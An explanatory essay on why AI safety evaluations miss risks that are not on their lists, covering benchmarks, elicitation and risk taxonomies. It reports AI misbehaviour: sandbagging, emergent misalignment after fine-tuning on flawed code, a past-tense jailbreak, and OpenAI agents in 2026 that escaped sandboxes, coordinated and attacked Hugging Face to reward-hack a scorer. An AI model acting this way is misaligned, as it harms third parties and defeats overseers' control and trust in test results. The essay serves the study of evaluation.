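# Evaluating AI safety when the list of possible harms is incomplete

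## What a safety evaluation is and why its list of risks is open-ended

A safety evaluation is an organised test of an AI system, meant to help people judge the harm that the system could cause. Developers, outside auditors and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute run these tests before and after a model's release. Companies and governments rely partly on evaluations when they make highly consequential decisions about releasing models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review with more than 100 expert contributors (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

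Every evaluation has a risk list, the set of harms that its designers want to detect. For a product with one job, that list can be fairly close to complete. But nobody can write a complete list for general-purpose AI, which includes systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the language models behind today's chatbots.

### The basic terms

Harm is damage to people, property, institutions or the environment. A hazard is a property or condition of a system, or of its setting, that can lead to harm. Risk is a possible harm together with its likelihood and severity. So a model's skill at writing attack code is a hazard, a hospital losing its patient records to a criminal who used that code is a harm, and the risk is that loss considered along with how probable it is and how bad it would be. (Usage varies. The glossary by Bengio and colleagues reserves "hazard" for events and activities,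 while the international standards that Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, review count high voltage and disease-causing agents as hazards in themselves.)

Evaluations come in several forms. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring rule, such as a few hundred multiple-choice questions about virology. It is easy to repeat and lets testers compare models. In red teaming, people or programs try to make the system behave harmfully, and they can change their approach as they learn how it responds. Both should be based on a threat model, which describes who or what could cause a harm and by which steps.

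Testers also separate what a model can do, its capability, from what it tends to do, its propensity. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential statement of the distinction, argued that developers need tests of both. Knowing that a locksmith can open a stranger's front door tells you little about whether he does.

Capability and propensity call for different evidence. A single success shows that a model has a capability, such as breaking into a practice server. Testing propensity takes many trials in many settings, because good behaviour in one setting is weak evidence of good behaviour in another. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of a model that says it does not object to being shut down. That statement is no evidence of how the model would act if it had a real opportunity to prevent the shutdown.

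A low score on a capability test may reflect a weak model or weak elicitation, and testers can't tell which from the score alone. Elicitation means trying to get a model to show everything it can do, by rewording the instructions, allowing more attempts, supplying software tools, or giving the model extra training on the task (fine-tuning). Ziosi and colleagues warn that testers may give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or poorer tools than its later users will have.

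### From a threat model to a decision

A safety evaluation usually starts by naming a harm and describing the route to it. Evaluators then design a task that stands in for the dangerous part of that route, run the task, and act on the result. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) follows these steps for cyberattacks in unusual detail.

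The evaluation started from the damage that attackers could do if AI made attacks much easier. Experts can take months to find a flaw that a software maker doesn't know about. The time and skill required stop many would-be attackers, and a model that did part of the work would reduce both.

The team described the route using a standard account of an attack as a chain of stages, from reconnaissance (gathering information about the target) to the attacker's final aim, such as stealing data. They studied more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of past breaches, and chose seven representative attack chains, including phishing, malware and denial of service. They based the choice on how common and severe the attacks were and how much an attacker would stand to gain from AI. They then used breach timelines and cost estimates from experts to look for bottlenecks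 in each chain, the stages that require the most time, money or skill from attackers.

Letting a model attack a real company would be irresponsible, so this evaluation used 50 challenges from an outside supplier instead. They were in the style of "capture the flag" exercises, where the solver must, for example, get past the defences of a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of information. The supplier had kept the challenges private, which makes it less likely that the answers were in the model's training data. An experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50.

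| Difficulty | Challenges | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Strawman (simplest) | 2 | 2 |
| Easy | 8 | 4 |
| Medium | 28 | 4 |
| Hard | 12 | 1 |

Rodriguez and colleagues concluded from this and their other evidence that the AI of the time mainly gave attackers more speed and scale, and did not yet give them breakthrough abilities. The finding applies to early 2025, and we can't assume later models would score the same. The conclusion also required judgement, because solving 11 puzzles is not the same as carrying out 11 attacks.

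Shevlane and colleagues say that a developer who gets a worrying result can recommend against release or change the release plan to deal with the risk. Rodriguez and colleagues say the results should also help defenders decide which stages of an attack to spend money defending against. Governments have also begun to intervene in release decisions. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time for capability assessments, and launched it publicly on 9 July 2026. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their cyber capabilities.

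The order of the steps matters because the choice of seven chains determined which bottlenecks the team could find, and those bottlenecks determined which challenges they looked for. If an attack belongs to none of the chains and shares none of their bottlenecks, no challenge was chosen with it in mind, so the final score is poor evidence about it either way. Choosing chains by prevalence is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, but it favours attacks that are already common, and records of past misuse don't include attacks that nobody has tried yet.

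Rodriguez and colleagues found this kind of gap in other researchers' cyber evaluations, which had concentrated on exploiting software flaws. Those evaluations had largely neglected reconnaissance, evading detection, and persistence (keeping a foothold in a system after the break-in), where the team thought models showed significant potential. A tester could have run the evaluations flawlessly and still missed that potential. No result on the 50 challenges could have revealed that the same model gives dangerous advice to people with eating disorders, because someone has to name that harm first and build a different test for it.

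### Why the list stays open

A passenger lift moves people and goods between the floors of one building. Its engineers know the shaft, the maximum load and the top speed before anyone steps inside, and they can work through what might go wrong. The car could fall, run too fast, move with its doors open or trap someone between floors. Most of these failures have a matching test. An inspector can load the car, trip the device that detects excess speed, and check that the brakes grip the rails. Engineers learned of some failures on their list from past accidents, and still nobody can prove that the list is complete. But the lift's job stays the same after it passes inspection.

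A bounded operating domain of this kind allows some industries to put numbers on acceptable risk. Ziosi and colleagues cite the US aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. To apply such a figure, engineers need to be able to list the failures and estimate how often each occurs. Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of performance at which they promise to add safeguards. These thresholds are a proxy for risk and leave out much of what determines whether harm follows, such as who is trying to cause it.

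The list of risks is open-ended partly because a general-purpose model has no single intended use. Risk management normally starts by defining a product's purpose, users and boundaries. But a language model drafts letters, writes software and answers medical questions, and other companies fine-tune it and build it into products for customers the original developer never meets. This makes it unclear whether an evaluation is testing the model alone or the model combined with a search engine and a client's database. Ziosi and colleagues find no standard way even to list such dependencies, and report that most organisations do not list possible misuses systematically.

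Developers also don't know in advance everything that a model will be able to do. Designers choose each of a lift's functions, but a language model acquires its abilities in training, as an automatic procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers to make the model better at, say, predicting the next word of a text. People find out afterwards what it has learnt. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. It had existed for many months before researchers showed that it did significantly better on some problems when prompted to write out intermediate steps, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. The model hadn't changed, so earlier tests that used plain questions had underestimated what it could do on those problems.

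Users then connect models to web browsers, company files, payment systems and programs that let a model run its own code. Such additions are called scaffolding. A chatbot that can explain how a bank transfer works may be able to make one when somebody gives it the password to an account. Shevlane and colleagues recommend testing models both with and without scaffolding. This is good advice for the tools that exist, but they also note that a model's future tools may include other models that nobody has released yet.

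The model's surroundings also change, so the risk can rise even if the model stays the same. Society may turn out to be less resilient than the testers assumed. Attackers also adapt, and Rodriguez and colleagues expect them to change their methods as AI changes the resources each stage of an attack requires. They therefore treat their set of attack chains like the basket of goods used to measure inflation, which statisticians need to revise as buying habits change.

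Testers can uncover hidden abilities sooner by trying harder to elicit them, and a developer can at least test a model with the obvious tools. But no one can yet test it with next year's tools or against next year's attackers.

### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how a system performs in tests before release and what happens when people use it. They write that test results do not reliably predict either usefulness or risk. The gap is hard to correct for because its direction varies. Benchmarks often seem to overstate how useful a system will be in practice, but a test can also understate a danger because models sometimes perform below their real ability during evaluations, which is known as sandbagging. Researchers have observed sandbagging in experiments.

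Their explanation has three parts, some more relevant to the open-ended list of risks than others. One is that many benchmarks don't measure the ability they claim to. For example, a model may use a shortcut to reach the right multiple-choice answer. This is a problem with how evaluations test for something already on the list, and a better benchmark could fix it.

Good benchmark scores also fail to predict behaviour in real use. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. This study bears more directly on the problem of an open-ended list of risks, because a friendly tone is not an obvious hazard and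 researchers had to test for it specifically to identify it as one.

Testers also cannot anticipate every way in which a system will fail. For example, researchers got past models' safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense. Everybody had listed the harm, but nobody had covered that phrasing. The list of harms is incomplete, and even a complete one would leave testers with far more situations than they could try.

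A United Nations scientific panel came to a similar view in July 2026. Its preliminary report called evaluation methods "underdeveloped", according to the Indian Express article *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*. This support is only partly independent, because Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the panel and also chaired the other report.

Bengio and colleagues warn that when red teaming finds no risks, it does not follow that the risks are low. The warning also applies beyond red teaming. Some critics go further and argue that unknown risks make safety evaluation futile. Whether or not they are right, people have to make release decisions with an incomplete list of risks. They therefore need to know how much confidence a pass justifies when the tests covered only the harms somebody had thought of, and how the people who design evaluations can lengthen the list.

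## Kinds of missing risk: untested, unlisted and unconceived

An evaluation can miss a danger because the testers ran a poor test for it, because they left it off their list, or because nobody had thought of it. A bigger testing budget would fix the poor test but might do nothing about a danger nobody has thought of, even though people tend to call all three "unknown risks".

### Three definitions

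An untested risk is on the risk list, but nobody has adequately tested for it. An unlisted risk is missing from the list, though many unlisted risks are already known to somebody. An unconceived risk is an unlisted risk that nobody has thought of yet.

Suppose a chain of pharmacies builds a chatbot to answer questions about medicines. The testers list two harms, wrong doses and leaked customer records. They try 500 questions about doses, all in English, although a third of the customers write in Spanish. Wrong doses in Spanish are then an untested risk. The testers also never consider a customer in despair who asks how many tablets would be fatal. Anyone who has worked on a crisis line could have warned them, so this risk is unlisted but not unconceived. (OpenAI left a gap of this sort in April 2025, when it released an update to its model GPT-4o without a specific test for flattery, a fault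 that researchers had already documented.)

Nobody can give a current example of an unconceived risk, because describing a risk requires conceiving of it. All the examples come from the past, and they are hard to verify because someone has to show that nobody had thought of the risk by a certain date.

A risk is still untested if the only test of it used weak elicitation, because such a test is not adequate. Careful people can disagree about how much effort is adequate.

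The distinction matters most when testers decide what to do next. They need a better test for an untested risk, but may only need to ask the right expert about an unlisted one. No expert knows about an unconceived risk yet, so testers have to explore the system without knowing what they are looking for, or watch for surprises once people use it.

### Three older schemes

The best-known scheme for sorting gaps in knowledge is the Rumsfeld matrix, named after Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary who spoke of "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns" at a press briefing in 2002. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) adapts the matrix to AI. One axis is whether people are aware of a risk. The other is whether they understand it, meaning that they have empirical knowledge of it or have verified how it occurs.

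Toxic language is a known known, because researchers have documented it and established ways to measure it. Known unknowns are risks that people expect without knowing what form they will take. An unknown known is a risk that someone has documented or worked out in theory but that safety testers overlook. One example is distribution shift, the drop in performance when a system is given data unlike its training data. Machine-learning researchers know it well, but safety tests rarely cover it. Unknown unknowns are behaviours that nobody foresaw and that gave no earlier sign. Most of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues sorted into these categories deal with known knowns.

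The matrix has no category for an untested risk. Toxic language remains a known known even if nobody has tested a new model for it. A company could therefore fill in all four boxes honestly and still not know which tests it had skipped.

Car makers use a different scheme. The standard ISO 21448 deals with dangers that arise when nothing in the vehicle is broken, as when a camera works to its specification but can't pick out a pedestrian against a low sun. It sorts driving scenarios into four areas:

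- known and not hazardous
- known and hazardous
- unknown and hazardous
- unknown and not hazardous

Developers try to shrink both hazardous areas until the remaining risk is acceptable. They change the design or restrict its use to deal with known scenarios, and use road driving and simulation to look for the others. The fourth area is a useful reminder that an untried situation may be safe. But the scheme suits a product whose harms are mostly familiar. A car maker may not have foreseen a lorry carrying a load of traffic lights, but it knows that the car might brake suddenly or hit something. With a general-purpose model, the type of harm may also be new.

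Nuclear engineers come closest to separating unlisted risks from unconceived ones. In probabilistic risk assessment, they model how equipment failures and operator mistakes could combine to damage a reactor, and estimate how often that would happen. In NUREG-1855, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission distinguishes uncertainty about the model's numbers, uncertainty about whether the model represents the plant correctly, and "completeness uncertainty", which concerns contributors to risk that are missing from the model.

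Analysts knowingly leave out some of those contributors. A model might cover a reactor at full power but omit the weeks when it is shut down for refuelling. Analysts can often put an upper limit on how much risk such an omission adds. They can't calculate the risk from contributors nobody has identified, but safety margins and several independent layers of protection offer some defence against it.

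The schemes line up only roughly.

| Kind of missing risk | Rumsfeld matrix | ISO 21448 | NUREG-1855 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untested | Known known or known unknown | Often a familiar harm in an untried scenario | Uncertainty about numbers or about the model |
| Unlisted, but known to someone | Unknown known | Hazardous, and unknown to the developer | Completeness uncertainty, whether or not the analysts knew of the omission |
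| Unconceived | Unknown unknown | Hazardous, and unknown to everyone | Completeness uncertainty, from a contributor nobody has identified |

### Unknown to whom, and new in what way

Whether a risk is unknown depends on who is assessing it and when. Yu and colleagues give the discovery of unanticipated instrumental subgoals in language models as an example of finding unknown unknowns. Instrumental subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown, help with almost any other goal. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had argued in 2008 that advanced goal-seeking systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. Finding such behaviour in a real language model was new, but the idea was about 14 years old, and a team that had read Omohundro could have listed it as a risk.

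A team surprised by a harm can usually support the claim that it didn't know about the harm, but not the much stronger claim that nobody did. Evaluation reports would be better if they recorded who drew up the list of harms, when, and what sources they consulted. Readers could then see whether a surprise came from the limits of human knowledge or from consulting too few sources.

Novelty also comes in levels. The lowest is a new wording, such as the past-tense requests, which is only a new instance of a listed risk. Yu and colleagues therefore class new jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) as known unknowns. A program that generates a thousand of them may show that a safeguard is weak without adding any harms to the list.

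The other extreme is a new type of harm. If a list contains only weapons, hacking and abuse, it has no entry for a user who relies on a chatbot so heavily that she stops seeing her friends. Rewording the hacking prompts will not reveal this harm. New hazards and new routes fall between the two extremes. In these cases, something unexpected about a system leads to a harm already on the list.

How new a risk looks also depends on how broadly the list describes the old ones. The entries "misuse" and "accidents" cover nearly everything but are too vague to guide testing. A reasonable rule is to count a risk as listed only if its entry would have led a competent tester to design a test that could catch it.

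### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported an effect they called emergent misalignment. (A misaligned model behaves in ways that conflict with what its developers intended.) They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a dataset that *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes as 6,000 requests for Python code with answers that contained security flaws. The users in these examples had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them.

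The researchers expected the model to write insecure code. When asked questions unrelated to programming, it also gave malicious advice, praised the Nazis and expressed a willingness to kill people.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original team's model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the team had picked afterwards for showing interesting behaviour, and 6% of the time on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance.

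Evans described the control experiments in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. When the team removed the flaws from the code, the misalignment went away. It also mostly went away when the user asked for the flaws, for instance for a computer security class. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to produce the full effect. It seems to matter that the answer could harm an unsuspecting user.

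Before publishing, the team asked some people to predict the result without telling them it was already known. The people surveyed did not expect it. This is modest evidence, as Evans calls it "a little survey", but he also knows of no theory or argument that had predicted the effect. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) write in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the original team found it by accident.

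Emergent misalignment was plausibly an unconceived hazard, but the harms it could lead to were already on many lists. Researchers knew that fine-tuning could weaken a model's safety training, but apparently nobody had listed the possibility that fine-tuning on a few thousand pieces of bad code could produce a model that praises the Nazis. The resulting kinds of misbehaviour were familiar. Schreiber and Goldstein used eight categories in their own test, including deception, power seeking and violence, and found each one in at least three earlier works.

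A tester with good questions about deception and violence could have caught the effect without knowing its cause. But she would have had to put those questions to a model that had just been fine-tuned on flawed code, and before 2025 she had little reason to. Even then she might have found nothing. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but among 12 open models it appeared consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). A tester who had the right idea but tried it on a small, cheap model would probably have dismissed the risk.

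Li and colleagues argue that the effect was foreseeable. Using models that had not yet had the harmful fine-tuning, they compared each model's internal representation of a test prompt with its average representation of the training examples. The closer the prompt was to that average, the worse the answer tended to be after fine-tuning. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and the "evilness" of the answers was −0.73, where −1 would mean that closer prompts always got more evil answers.

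This is good evidence that the effect follows a pattern, although the figure somewhat overstates how strong the pattern is. It averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and uses the layer of each model that gave the best result, though many other layers show the same tendency. It is weaker evidence that anyone could have foreseen the effect. The method ranks prompts by how badly a model will answer them, and it was applied after the effect was known. Only someone who already suspected that bad code could produce evil answers would have thought to apply it earlier.

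Other researchers question how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes it as more brittle than earlier work implied. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but differences in answer length explained most of the apparent improvement. Schreiber and Goldstein found that stopping training earlier avoided misalignment entirely in 71% of the cases where it had appeared, while the model still learned at least 90% of the coding task. However, *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment after training on insecure code in all four model families tested, which included GPT-4o and two very large open models.

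These findings affect how likely and how avoidable the risk seems, but not whether anyone had thought of it in 2024. For a developer today, the risk no longer counts as unconceived, because the effect has been published. Evans gives the example of the "helpful-only" models that Anthropic trains to answer every request so that it can measure their dangerous abilities. Some of them turned out to be somewhat misaligned, which Anthropic had not intended and its staff had not noticed while using them. By the time this was discovered, there was already a large literature on emergent misalignment.

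### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not plan to release. Each ran as an agent, meaning it could use tools and work through a long task by itself. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes, closed environments intended to keep them off the internet and apart from each other.

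About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages anyway, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. The agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into parts of its production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents four days later.

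The trouble began with tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. OpenAI's and METR's reports differ on the purpose of the attack. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions to copy, while METR concluded that most wanted information about the automatic scorer so that they could fool it. Both are forms of reward hacking, which means getting a good score in a way the designers did not intend.

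Someone had already listed much of this as a risk. OpenAI calls reward hacking a long-standing problem and points to its own work on it from a decade earlier. Its sandbox controls were meant to prevent unauthorised network activity, among other things. The evaluation existed because OpenAI thought its models might be good at breaking into computers.

But these entries were on different lists. The evaluation tested capability rather than propensity, so its designers had not set it up to detect whether a model would attack an outside company without instructions. It was only after the incident that OpenAI wrote a test of how prone its models are to compromise infrastructure during this evaluation. An attack on a third party was therefore unlisted for the evaluation, even though the sandbox's builders had listed an escape onto the internet.

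OpenAI says three things combined to defeat its controls: separate runs of the evaluation coordinated unexpectedly, the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in supporting software, and they reached the internet by indirect paths. An unknown software flaw is a small novelty of the "new wording" sort, because security engineers assume such flaws exist and build several layers of defence for that reason. The coordination is more plausibly new, and OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a collective of AI agents attacking without authorisation.

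Even so, it is hard to call the coordination unconceived. Yu and colleagues cite a benchmark that had already revealed spontaneous harmful behaviour among interacting agents. People inside OpenAI had also seen early forms of it. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a file. Around 26 May an internal team observed agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the same kind of activity in a run of this evaluation, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

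OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know about the message board or what the communication meant. So one team at the company had seen a hazard that the people with the power to act on it didn't know about. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response, but it also calls the incident "a rare and unexpected confluence of events".

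The choice of words matters because it affects who is blamed. A company cannot be faulted for missing a risk that no one had conceived of, but calling the risk unlisted suggests that the company should have asked others what risks they knew of, and calling it untested suggests that it should have run the tests. A developer explaining an accident therefore has an interest in calling the risk unconceived, and a critic may be too quick to call it untested.

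The independent evidence is inconclusive. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and relied heavily on AI agents they call "often-unreliable" to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. Their remit did not include the earlier incidents in training, and they did not see OpenAI's report before publication. The public therefore relies mainly on OpenAI for information about the spring warnings. The company's admissions are credible because they embarrass it, but they may be incomplete.

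The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to establish whether misbehaviour emerged suddenly or unexpectedly, and whether particular training runs had reinforced it. OpenAI's review partly answers this. Its researchers checked the records of one training run behind the main model and found that agents tried to probe their surroundings more often as training went on, and that unauthorised sharing between agents became more serious. The training process had rewarded some of this behaviour. Because this evidence was in OpenAI's records before the attack, "unlisted" or "untested" describes most of the incident better than "unconceived".

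## The argument that unknown risks make evaluation futile

No company can test for a harm that nobody has thought of. Some people go further and doubt that safety evaluation is worth much at all. In its strongest form, their argument runs like this:

1. No list of the harms that a general-purpose AI system could cause is complete.
2. An evaluation is evidence only about the harms on its list.
3. The harms missing from the list may make up most of the expected harm.
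4. So a pass is no evidence that the system is safe, and it should not affect the decision to release it.

Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's severity multiplied by its probability. Several researchers have given good reasons to believe one or another of the first three claims, but none of those discussed below argues for the fourth.

### Whether anyone can complete the list

A developer who treats a pass as proof of safety is assuming that the list of possible harms was complete. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) want developers to state and defend that assumption. They call it "comprehensive threat modeling", meaning that the evaluators have considered every way the system could cause harm, including ways that only the system might find. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI.

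They think developers may be able to justify the assumption for misuse, where evaluators have to find every route that a malicious person could find. This is hard if that person works for a well-funded state, but evaluators can at least hire people with similar training. The assumption is much harder to justify for an AI system acting on its own, which may notice routes that no human would. A companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), describes a hypothetical language model, also trained on genomic data, that spots a biological threat people have missed. Because the example is hypothetical, it shows only that such a route is possible.

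Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, concludes that the number of possible applications of general-purpose models has made evaluating their risk "intractable", and blames the lack of any description of where the models will operate. Makers of self-driving cars write an "operational design domain", which sets out the conditions in which the car should work, such as a motorway in clear weather. Assessors can then look for hazards within those conditions. Developers of general-purpose models provide no such description.

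Khlaaf means this as a reason to narrow the question, though it sounds like an endorsement of the futility argument. She points out that aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design and have no procedure for approving vehicles in general. She wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a model, including who will use it and whose data it will handle.

Her remedy should work well for a business that controls what its model does, but it is less useful for an agent that can leave its assigned setting. OpenAI meant the agents that attacked Hugging Face to stay inside sealed test environments, so a description of their intended domain would have left out the place where the harm occurred. Assessors would also have needed to ask how the agents might get out, as Khlaaf recommends.

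No list of possible harms is complete, including those for lifts and aircraft, which engineers still test. A list may lack one rare failure or half of the common ones, and we can't tell which just from knowing that it is incomplete.

### What a test reveals about harms it did not cover

Some critics doubt that testing a model can show whether it is safe, even for harms that are on the list. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that safety depends mostly on the setting in which people use a model. One of their examples is a phishing email, which can look exactly like an ordinary message with a deadline and a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link. Because the model never sees that page, the only way to make it refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails at all.

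Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they think the argument applies less strongly to problems such as accidents and reward hacking. They also make exceptions for content that is harmful whatever the user does with it, such as sexual images of children. They want red teaming to continue, but with a different aim. Since somebody can always misuse a model, they want red teamers to find out what new things attackers can do, rather than whether misuse is possible, so that defenders have time to prepare. In *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, O'Keefe (2024) replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful.

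People can also easily read too much into a score with a broad name. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) criticises the habit of treating a few influential benchmarks as measures of general ability. Such benchmarks lack construct validity for that purpose, meaning that they don't measure what people take them to measure. The paper is about claims of progress in AI, not safety tests, but people can make the same mistake with a safety score if they assume that a model that has passed tests for twenty harms is safe in general.

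Even so, a test can provide evidence about a harm it didn't cover if that harm shares a cause with one it did cover. Suppose testers are checking whether a model can break into a server and find that it loses track of any task that takes more than ten minutes. The same weakness would make it worse at running a long fraud, even if fraud wasn't on their list.

Different bad tendencies can share a cause. In research on emergent misalignment, one round of fine-tuning produced several kinds of misbehaviour. A tester who had listed only one of them would still have had some warning of the others.

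There is also statistical evidence of common causes, although it isn't entirely reassuring. *Limitations*, part of a textbook from the French Centre for AI Safety (CeSIA), describes a 2024 finding by Ren and colleagues that many safety properties are closely tied to general capabilities. A more capable model may become better at both answering truthfully and breaking into servers, so a good score on a listed safety test could accompany more danger elsewhere.

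Developers can also weaken the link between listed and unlisted harms by using the list to decide what to fix. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) defended policies in which a company commits to adding safeguards or pausing when its models reach certain dangerous abilities. One commenter objected that "We're training on the test set," so solving all the known problems is not enough for safety.

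As a basic rule, machine learning researchers keep some examples out of training, because a model can do well on examples it has seen without learning anything that carries over to new ones. Similarly, a developer who fixes each listed fault separately may clear the list without fixing the underlying cause. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) makes the related point that a task precise enough to benchmark is also precise enough to optimise for.

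The commenter wondered whether keeping some known problems unpublished might help. Safety measures that solved problems their designers didn't know about would deserve somewhat more confidence. The suggestion is good, but it makes sense only if success on the withheld problems is evidence about problems that nobody has found. So even this critic seems to accept that a test can provide evidence about harms that weren't on the developer's list.

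More damagingly, a pass can be weak evidence even about the listed harms. A model passes a test of dangerous capabilities when it fails to do the task, and it may fail because of weak elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart accept that successes establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but they put little weight on failures.

Barnett and Thiergart give the example of GPT-4 Turbo's results on the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. The model at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow flaws, a common type of software weakness. When researchers on a project called Naptime gave it better scaffolding, it exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

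They conclude that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound, which is right if the bound has to be certain. But the first result came from a weaker set-up. If a model still failed after skilled people had spent weeks trying to help it succeed, that would be much better evidence that it lacked the ability.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that, for misuse, testers need only be better than attackers at drawing out what the model can do. They don't accept that this is enough for a system acting on its own, which might deliberately do badly on the test or use abilities that no tester had found.

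### How much of the harm is off the list

Sometimes the harm missing from the list turns out to be the important one. In 1930 the chemist Thomas Midgley inhaled a new refrigerant gas and used it to blow out a candle, to show that it was neither poisonous nor flammable. He was right on both counts, but nobody at the time had thought to check whether it could damage the ozone layer. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that gases of this family, the chlorofluorocarbons, could destroy it.

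General-purpose AI may bring surprises of that size. But the futility argument includes no estimate of how much of the expected harm is unlisted, and Barnett and Thiergart don't offer one either. Chlorofluorocarbons are a poor guide to how often such surprises happen, because people forget the many products that didn't go badly wrong.

Counting the missing harms wouldn't show whether evaluation is futile, because harms differ in severity. A thousand unlisted harms could all be minor, and testers have good reason to start their lists with the worst dangers they know of. But one unlisted catastrophe could outweigh all the listed harms combined.

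Even a reliable figure for the unlisted share of expected harm could mislead. Suppose listed harms account for 60 units of expected harm and unlisted harms for 40. The developer runs its tests, adds safeguards and cuts the listed harm to 10. Unlisted harms now make up 80% of what remains, up from 40%, although they are no larger than before and the total has halved. A high unlisted share might therefore be the result of a successful evaluation.

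Both the amount of unlisted harm and its share therefore matter for a decision. Whether evaluators can estimate that amount from test results is a separate and more technical question.

### Why the conclusion does not follow

A test result can change the decision even if the critics are right that most of the expected harm is unlisted and that the tests provide no information about it.

Suppose a system has 100 units of expected harm, 90 of them from unlisted harms, and a 90% chance of passing its tests. A pass would lower the estimate of listed harm from 10 units to 2, and a fail would raise it to 82.

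| | Listed harm | Unlisted harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| After a pass | 2 | 90 | 92 |
| After a fail | 82 | 90 | 172 |

If the benefits of release are worth 120 on the same scale, the developer should release the system after a pass and hold it back after a fail. If they are worth 95, the developer should not release it untested but could release it after a pass. The numbers are invented and real decisions are more complicated, but one counterexample is enough to show that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

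If the benefits are worth only 50, no test result can justify release, because the unlisted harm alone outweighs them. The futility argument is closest to being right in this case, since a pass should not affect the decision. But the decision is to withhold the system, so the argument does not support a developer who wants to skip the tests and release it anyway.

Barnett and Thiergart come close to this position. They want regulators to require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and outside experts to review them. They say development of a high-risk system should stop if the tests reveal unacceptable danger, or if the experts don't think the assumptions are very likely to hold. They also believe that nobody can currently justify many of these assumptions, so a regulator who agreed with them and applied the rule strictly would probably halt work on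 any high-risk system, whatever the tests found.

*Declare and Justify* still recommends that developers run the tests when nobody can justify the assumptions, because the results contain useful information about what a model can do. The companion paper adds that the tests can also reveal possible misuses and give governments concrete evidence to discuss. But Barnett and Thiergart reject using a pass to argue that a system is safe when nobody has justified the assumptions behind it.

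Commenters on Christiano's post argued over the same issue. One thought that the chance of a catastrophe from an unknown cause was reason enough to stop, unless there was a clear argument that a bit more scaling would help safety. Another pointed out that a pause in AI development would deal with unlisted risks by default, whereas a policy triggered by evaluations would not. Someone replied that unknown risks were a valid concern, but that nobody could "move the burden of proof by fiat". Governments and developers would need more reason to stop than the possibility of a catastrophe from an unknown risk.

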